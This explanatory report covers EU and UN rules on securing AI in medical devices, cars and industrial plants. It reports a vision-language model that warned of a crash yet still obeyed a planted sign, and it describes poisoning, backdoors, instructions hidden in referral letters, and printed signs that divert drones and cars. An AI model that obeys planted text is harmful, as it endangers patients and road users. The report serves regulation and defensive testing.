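Two EU laws are relevant to the security of the medication assistant when it is sold in Europe. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied to medical devices, including software, since 2021. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and its Article 15 explicitly mentions attacks on AI models, unlike the US law on device security. As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices, and EU politicians are still arguing over whether they should.

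### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In the Act, robustness means coping with errors and faults and cybersecurity means coping with attackers, but machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A maker that shows its assistant can handle typing errors and blurred scans has therefore addressed robustness but not cybersecurity.

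The security paragraph begins with a general rule that systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", as quoted in *AI contracts*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. It then lists weaknesses specific to AI and requires the maker to have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that exploit them. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reproduces the wording.

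| Named in Article 15 | What the attacker does | Example in the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Adds false discharge notes to the fine-tuning set |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates a pre-trained component used in training | Plants a backdoor in the foundation model |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Designs an input that makes the model err | Hides an instruction in a referral letter |
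| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts protected information | Coaxes the model into revealing another patient's data |
| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model itself | Uses a phrasing that reliably produces wrong doses |

Article 15's definition of evasion covers any input designed to cause a mistake, though the article does not mention prompt injection. This definition fits a planted instruction better than the FDA's draft definition, which refers to incorrect classifications.

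The phrase "unauthorised third parties" makes the rule's scope less certain. A patient who manipulates a prescribing chatbot to get opioids is an authorised user, and so is a clinic that sends a letter through the normal import route, even if someone there has tampered with the text. A maker could argue that the rule does not cover such cases, though a regulator could answer that permission to use a product does not include permission to subvert it.

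### What "where appropriate" leaves open

The list of measures applies only "where appropriate". Lewis Silkin reads this to mean that protection should be proportionate to the risks and circumstances. Some flexibility is sensible, since a dose calculator that reads only numbers from the hospital's laboratory needs no defence against hidden text.

The wording also leaves the maker to decide what rate of successful attacks is too high. In Gray Swan's tests, planted instructions compromised the models at rates from 2.3% to 94.3%. Article 15 also does not specify whether a maker must assume an adaptive attacker, or whether a dose limit outside the model counts as a measure against evasion. The dose limit probably does count, since the duty applies to the system and not only to the model.

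The rest of Article 15 gives little guidance on measuring cybersecurity. Its paragraph on measuring performance, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, refers to accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" but does not mention cybersecurity. Makers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity against which the maker tested the system and any known circumstances that may affect it, but neither article prescribes a measure such as an attack success rate. A hospital could therefore learn that an assistant is 97% accurate but be unable to compare its security with a rival product's.

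Legal scholars have tried to make the standard more precise. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art mitigation, and criteria for adjusting security controls to the risk. No court has to follow these proposals. A maker would do best to write down, for each attack in its threat model, either the control or the reason why none is needed.

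### How the medical device rules fit in

The MDR already requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also specify the IT security measures the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. These duties suit stolen logins and network intruders better than an instruction planted in a referral letter, because the letter arrives by a route the hospital has authorised.

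The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on how to apply the rules, gives more detail in its cybersecurity guidance, MDCG 2019-16. The guidance calls for security from the design stage onwards and for security risk management alongside safety risk management. It describes testing as the main way to verify security, with methods such as fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing, which are close to those on the FDA's list. The guidance is not binding, and it predates medical products built on large language models.

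A second document, MDCG 2025-6, explains how the MDR and the AI Act work together. The group wrote it with the board of national AI authorities in 2025, before the EU changed the dates. It treats the two laws as complementary, so a maker can cover both in one set of technical documents. It also explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if the MDR requires an outside body to assess that device.

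The medication assistant would almost certainly qualify. Under the MDR, software that informs treatment decisions normally belongs in at least class IIa, the lowest class in which all devices need an outside assessment. In the United States, the same product might not count as a device.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a third EU law, sets security requirements for most products with digital elements, including security updates and an SBOM. Its main duties apply from December 2027, but it excludes products covered by the MDR. In the insulin control loop that Mitra and colleagues analysed, the home router would come under the Cyber Resilience Act and the app under the MDR. The Cyber Resilience Act could still help the patient, because the attack they described began with an unpatched router.

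Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Medical devices are excluded from the Cyber Resilience Act, so their makers have to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 directly.

### Who checks the evidence

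In the EU, makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices hire a notified body to assess their products before sale, rather than applying to a single agency like the FDA. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved for this work. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the notified body will check the Act's requirements, including Article 15, as part of its assessment under the MDR.

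The law does not require an independent attack test. Article 9 of the AI Act obliges makers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but they can use their own staff. The notified body examines the results and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must test the system itself. It can also get access to the trained model, but only after other ways of checking have failed. How thoroughly the assistant is tested against attacks may therefore depend on which notified body the maker hires and how much its reviewers know about prompt injection.

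The AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but this requirement applies to companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models. Their tests target systemic risks, such as large-scale misuse, and are unlikely to reveal that a model omits allergies when a letter contains an instruction to do so.

The Act will give device makers some leverage over these suppliers. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model will have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines, and the exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The FDA's proposed file on foundation models, by contrast, would be voluntary. But the European duty is postponed along with Article 15's requirements for devices, so a maker negotiating a contract in 2026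 cannot yet rely on it to get these terms.

Notified bodies also need approval for AI work. The Omnibus sets up a list of codes that describe what each body is competent to assess. Generative AI has its own code, and agentic AI falls under the code for emerging technologies. A body that has only assessed image classifiers should therefore not be able to take on the medication assistant without showing that it understands generative models.

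Bodies already approved under device law may assess the AI requirements for a transitional period if authorities have checked certain competences. They must apply for AI Act approval within 18 months of the Omnibus taking effect, by 27 January 2028, which is about six months before the requirements start to apply to medical devices. If authorities process the applications slowly, makers could find few bodies able to assess their devices.

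### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists separately.

Medical devices stay under the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act sorts product laws into two lists, and Article 15 applies directly to products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR. For products covered by Section B, which includes the rules on vehicle approval, the EU must instead write similar requirements into each product's own law. The Omnibus moved only machinery from Section A to Section B.

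A system on the market before August 2028 is also exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a hospital could buy an assistant in 2030 that never had to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus does not say whether replacing a product's foundation model is a significant change, which would end its exemption. If it is, a maker might keep an old model to avoid a new assessment, although newer models often resist planted instructions better. If it isn't, the maker could replace the part most open to attack and keep the exemption. Regulators should count the replacement as significant but make the assessment quick when the only purpose of the change is better security.

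### The missing cybersecurity standard

The EU expects technical standards to turn Article 15 into concrete tasks. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, numbered prEN 18282.

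The standards are late, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave as a reason for postponing the duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they must comply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reported in May that the full set was not expected before late 2026. Manufacturers planning tests now may have to work without a final cybersecurity standard, and therefore without an agreed test method for Article 15. MDCG 2019-16 remains the closest thing to an official European list of tests, but it contains nothing specific to language models.

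The content of the standard will matter more than its date. If it requires testing only against a fixed set of known attacks, a product could pass with defences like the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke. A useful standard would require testers who know the defences, a stated number of attempts, and separate results for each kind of harm. It would also require a test that assumes the model is hostile, because the dose limit and the allergy check have to work in that situation.

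### Duplicated duties or a gap

Device makers want the AI rules to be part of medical device law. *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a paper by the German industry association BVMed, argues that two overlapping laws create conflicting obligations. It also pointed out in March that neither the standards nor the approved notified bodies existed yet. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the European industry association MedTech Europe, proposes writing the AI requirements into the MDR annex that contains its safety requirements. Makers would meet the same AI requirements, but through the system that already evaluates devices in their clinical context.

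The European Commission had already moved in this direction with its December 2025 proposal to simplify the MDR, *Vereinfachung der Vorschriften über Medizinprodukte und In-vitro-Diagnostika* (2025), which would also change the AI Act's lists of product laws. Medical Device Network (2026) reports that Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B. The governments did not accept this in the Omnibus negotiations, and MedTech Europe called the result "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought" (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

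Opponents fear that the duties would disappear instead of moving. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU product laws and found AI-specific requirements only in the one on machinery, which covers only some aspects. The paper concludes that taking these products out of the AI Act would amount to deregulation. The German TÜV companies behind the lab earn money from testing and certification, so they have an interest in strict rules, but some also assess devices under the MDR and would keep that work either way.

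The German Medical Association accepts moving the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the MDR only if they are written there in full (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). It does not want them left to delegated acts, which the Commission adopts under powers the legislators gave it. It is especially concerned about human oversight, since doctors remain responsible for decisions that include a machine's suggestions.

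Device makers' complaint that the AI Act duplicates the MDR is strongest for paperwork. Both laws require risk management, technical documentation and a quality management system, and a small firm gains nothing from describing the same process twice. The complaint is much weaker for attacks such as poisoned training data or planted instructions. The MDR's general security duties could extend to these attacks, much as the FDA's do, but the MDR does not name them.

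To reduce duplication, the Omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit specific AI Act duties where a product law gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. For medical devices, these limits would probably cover much of the documentation but not Article 15's list of attacks.

MedTech Europe concedes that a switch could leave a period in which neither set of rules clearly applies, and an expert quoted by Medical Device Network expects a "disorderly transition". For machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties would have started. If the EU moves medical devices, it should avoid such a gap by setting a similar deadline and keeping Article 15 in force until the replacement applies.

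This is still unresolved. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the MDR reform, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and wants the Commission to propose rules for AI devices through delegated acts, the method the German doctors distrust. It also wants to allow some device updates without a full new assessment. The position is not law, and Parliament still has to negotiate with the national governments. For the medication assistant, the negotiators would need to make clear that a new foundation model is not one of those updates.

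## Cars, robots and industrial plants

A doctor has time to reject a medication assistant's draft, but a car carries out a steering model's commands immediately. At 50 km/h the car travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so a person who needs that long to notice a wrong command may be too late to correct it.

The attacker also has easier access. Someone has to get a malicious letter into a hospital, but a camera on a public street records whatever anyone puts in front of it. A hospital can remove text from a scan before the model processes it, but a car can't discard all text from its camera images because it has to read road signs.

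### Trials with drones, cars and a small robot

Some researchers place a vision-language model between a vehicle's cameras and its ordinary controller. The model looks at the images and writes a short command, such as to stop or turn, and the controller carries it out. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether text placed in the scene could change that command. They used GPT-4o and a small open model, InternVL2.5, in three tasks:

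- A drone has to make an emergency landing and chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one.
- DriveLM, a driving system, receives images from six cameras and chooses an action, for example at a crossing with pedestrians on it.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, looks for a particular police car among other vehicles.

The threat model assumes that the attacker cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software, but can query the same model beforehand and knows its general instructions. The researchers used an automated search to find signs that worked on one set of images, then tested them on images the search had not used. The table shows the share of these new images on which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

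| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes when it wasn't under attack, but it was easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its being better at reading text. The paper's introduction gives a 95.5% success rate for tracking, but the highest figure in its tables is 92.5%.

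The team also ran simulated flights, in which the view changed as the drone moved. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign. All the runs repeated the same flight past the same two roofs, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a sign would work in other places.

In the real-world trial, the researchers put a second robot in front of a small robot car, so the correct command was to stop. They then added a printed sign. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and in 92.5% when it stood to the side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The rates for InternVL2.5 were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. These are rates of commands the models gave in response to photos from the car's camera, not of collisions.

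One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, but still gave the command to move forward because of the sign. Asking a model to describe the dangers before it acts is therefore not a reliable safeguard. In a separate test, a planted sign made GPT-4o choose a turn even though a real stop sign was in view.

Both models date from 2024, and neither was built for driving. Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences or commercial vehicles, which might have radar and automatic braking. Some signs also failed. In two of the paper's examples, DriveLM saw pedestrians crossing and correctly did not move.

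A developer might require the model to give the same command three times in a row before the car moves. This works well against random errors. If GPT-4o wrongly orders the car forward 2% of the time and the errors are independent, three in a row happen about eight times in a million. But a sign that triggers the command 82% of the time would trigger it three times in a row 55% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same sign stays in view.

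### Telling genuine signs from planted ones

Burbano and colleagues consider two simple defences and find both inadequate. A vehicle could accept instructions only from people it can authenticate, which might work in a household but not on a public road. It could also ignore all text, but then it would miss legitimate instructions from road workers. They cite online videos of autonomous vehicles already struggling with road workers' signs. They argue that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

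*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind, which compares text with what else is visible. The researchers repeated the rooftop attack and added city driving with six cameras. The unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, and it ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign when told to drive forward. With the defence, the model stopped at the closed road and chose a safe roof.

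These are individual scenes, so they don't show how often the defence works. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong before anyone adapted an attack to them. But the closed road shows that a good test has to include real signs as well as planted ones, because a vehicle that ignored all text would score perfectly against planted signs and still drive into the roadworks.

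*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of printed text in an office, a single-floor building and an outdoor road setting, again on older models such as GPT-4o. The attack was much less effective when the model could not read the text well. Success rates from clear photographs may therefore overstate the danger to a vehicle that passes a sign at a distance, though a vehicle heading towards the sign sees it more clearly as it approaches.

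The way a system uses language matters too. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a planner that runs on the car's own computer and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. When the camera images were kept the same, removing an explanatory sentence from the accompanying text shortened the planned path by 0.10 metres on average, or by 0.24 metres when the planner had no data on the car's own motion. Both changes are small, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds.

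The study did not test attacks, and the researchers warn that language may outweigh camera input in some of their examples. Still, the difference between the two figures suggests that a planner depends less on text when it has physical measurements, such as the car's speed, which an attacker can't change by putting up a sign.

### How regulators approve cars

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to cars, because vehicles have their own approval rules. The main security rule is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

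Approval has two stages. First, a national authority assesses the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks from development until the last vehicle of a type is out of use. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, also tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. The EU's device rules guarantee a weaker check, since a notified body can often rely on the maker's own tests. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on attacks and on whether its protections still work.

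Only vehicle manufacturers can get this approval, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. A manufacturer that bought a driving model would need a contract allowing it to test the model against misleading scenes. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity, which should include replacing the model.

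The regulation's annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. They include forged radio messages, corrupted updates and malicious software, but not misleading signs or other text in the scene. The nearest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Neither fits well, because a camera that photographs a planted sign is working correctly. One of the annex's main remedies, verifying that a message is authentic, doesn't work for a printed sign because the sign carries nothing to verify.

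An authority would have good grounds to treat a sign as covered by the regulation, because the risk assessment must include the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk". After the published attacks on vision-language models, it would be hard to call this risk irrelevant to a car that uses such a model. A manufacturer could still argue that a sign falls outside the regulation, which defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. The regulation does not prescribe such a test, so whether anyone runs one depends on the manufacturer and the authority.

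Two industry standards give engineers more detail. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a process and minimum criteria for security engineering throughout a vehicle's life, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), which also cites an analysis that found the standard too abstract. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, UN documents on interpreting Regulation 155 refer to the standard. A team that follows the process properly should list hostile scenes in its threat model, but the standard has no test or pass mark for them.

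The other standard, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, specifically unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs and by errors in the system (ISO, 2024). No main clause title in ISO's August 2024 draft mentions attacks. Manipulated scenes could fit in the clauses on testing and safety analysis, and there may be a chance to add them because the standard has been marked for revision since February 2026.

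A UN forum also adopted new rules for driverless cars in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects them to take effect in January 2027. Session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe an approach that relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough) and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass/fail tests. This suits driving, where nobody can list every situation in advance, but it makes the choice of scenes in the safety case especially important. Authorities should ask for scenes that somebody has deliberately made misleading, because ordinary traffic data will contain few of them.

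### Language models in industrial plants

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the operation of pumps, valves and turbines. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary advice on using AI with it, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Its version history lists only this first release.

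The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because a model can invent a plausible reading or explanation and mislead the operators. They also list prompt injection among the risks.

The agencies describe a plant in layers, with sensors, controllers and control rooms at the bottom and business networks at the top. Machine-learning models that predict faults typically work in the lower layers, while language models typically work in the business layers on data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend that the plant send this data out instead of giving the AI system lasting access to the control network. An attacker who takes over the model then has no direct connection to the machinery.

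People can still carry a bad instruction back into the plant. Suppose an AI maintenance assistant reads a contractor's report containing planted text and then advises an engineer to raise an alarm threshold. If the engineer enters the new value, the attack has bypassed a one-way connection. The agencies advise training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. In this example, the engineer could measure the machine's vibration before changing the threshold, since the planted text cannot alter that measurement.

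The agencies also want plants to limit active control by AI when no person is involved. They warn that problems may escalate before operators notice them. So where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. The trial with 225 physicians is a reason not to rely on human approval alone.

A plant should set limits on the AI's performance and return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls outside them. It should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators need to practise working without the AI, because relying on it heavily can erode the skills they would use when it fails. The agencies want buyers to be able to switch off AI features, and want vendors to tell buyers about signs that the AI can give improper advice.

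### A simple controller that overrides the complex one

Engineers have long guarded against unreliable controllers by adding a second, much simpler controller that watches one physical quantity and takes over when that quantity reaches a limit. For example, if a language model adjusts the heating of a chemical vessel that can safely hold 10 bar, a separate pressure switch can cut the heating at 8 bar and a mechanical valve can release pressure at 9 bar. Neither device processes text, so an instruction planted in the model's input cannot change how they work.

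A car can have a similar controller for braking. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the distance is about 23 metres. If radar detects a stationary obstacle closer than that, the controller brakes, whatever the model has ordered. In the robot-car trial, such a controller could have stopped the car before it hit the obstacle.

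The benefit depends on the second controller not failing for the same reason as the first:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{model fooled}) \times P(\text{controller fails} \mid \text{model fooled})$$

If a sign fools the model 82% of the time and the controller fails once in 1,000 uses, the attack causes an accident about once in 1,200 attempts. If the controller relied on the same model to detect obstacles, it could fail almost every time the sign fooled the model. The controller therefore needs its own sensor and processor, the power to override the model, and an update channel that the model's supplier cannot use. It should also be simple enough for engineers to test every case.

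Some attacks remain possible within the limits. An attacker could keep the vessel just under 8 bar for months and wear it out. An attacker could also trigger a limit on purpose, for example by fooling a car's radar to make it brake hard in fast traffic, or by faking a pressure reading to shut down a plant. A good design needs a safe state as well as a limit, and the safe state depends on the machine. A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone with a failing battery has to land.

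Simple limits exist for only some decisions:

| Decision | Possible independent limit | What a fooled model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in a vessel | Pressure switch and relief valve | Wear out the vessel or waste material |
| Speed towards an obstacle | Automatic braking triggered by radar | Take the wrong road or stop without reason |
| Where a drone lands | Depth sensor that rejects uneven or occupied ground | Land on an empty roof that the attacker controls |
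| Which car a drone follows | None | Follow the wrong car |
| Dose of a drug | Maximum for the patient | Choose a harmful dose below the maximum |
| Diagnosis | None | Miss a disease or name the wrong one |

The first three limits work because a sensor can measure the danger directly. The wrong car's speed and position don't show that it is the wrong one. A diagnosis poses the same problem. A second program that checked it would need about as much medical knowledge as the model, so it would no longer be simple.

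Diagnostic AI also has no obvious safe state. An industrial controller can close a valve if something may be wrong, but withholding a diagnosis may delay urgent treatment. Fixed checks can block some of the orders that follow from a wrong diagnosis, but a missed tumour leads to no order to block, so a radiologist has to read the scan independently.
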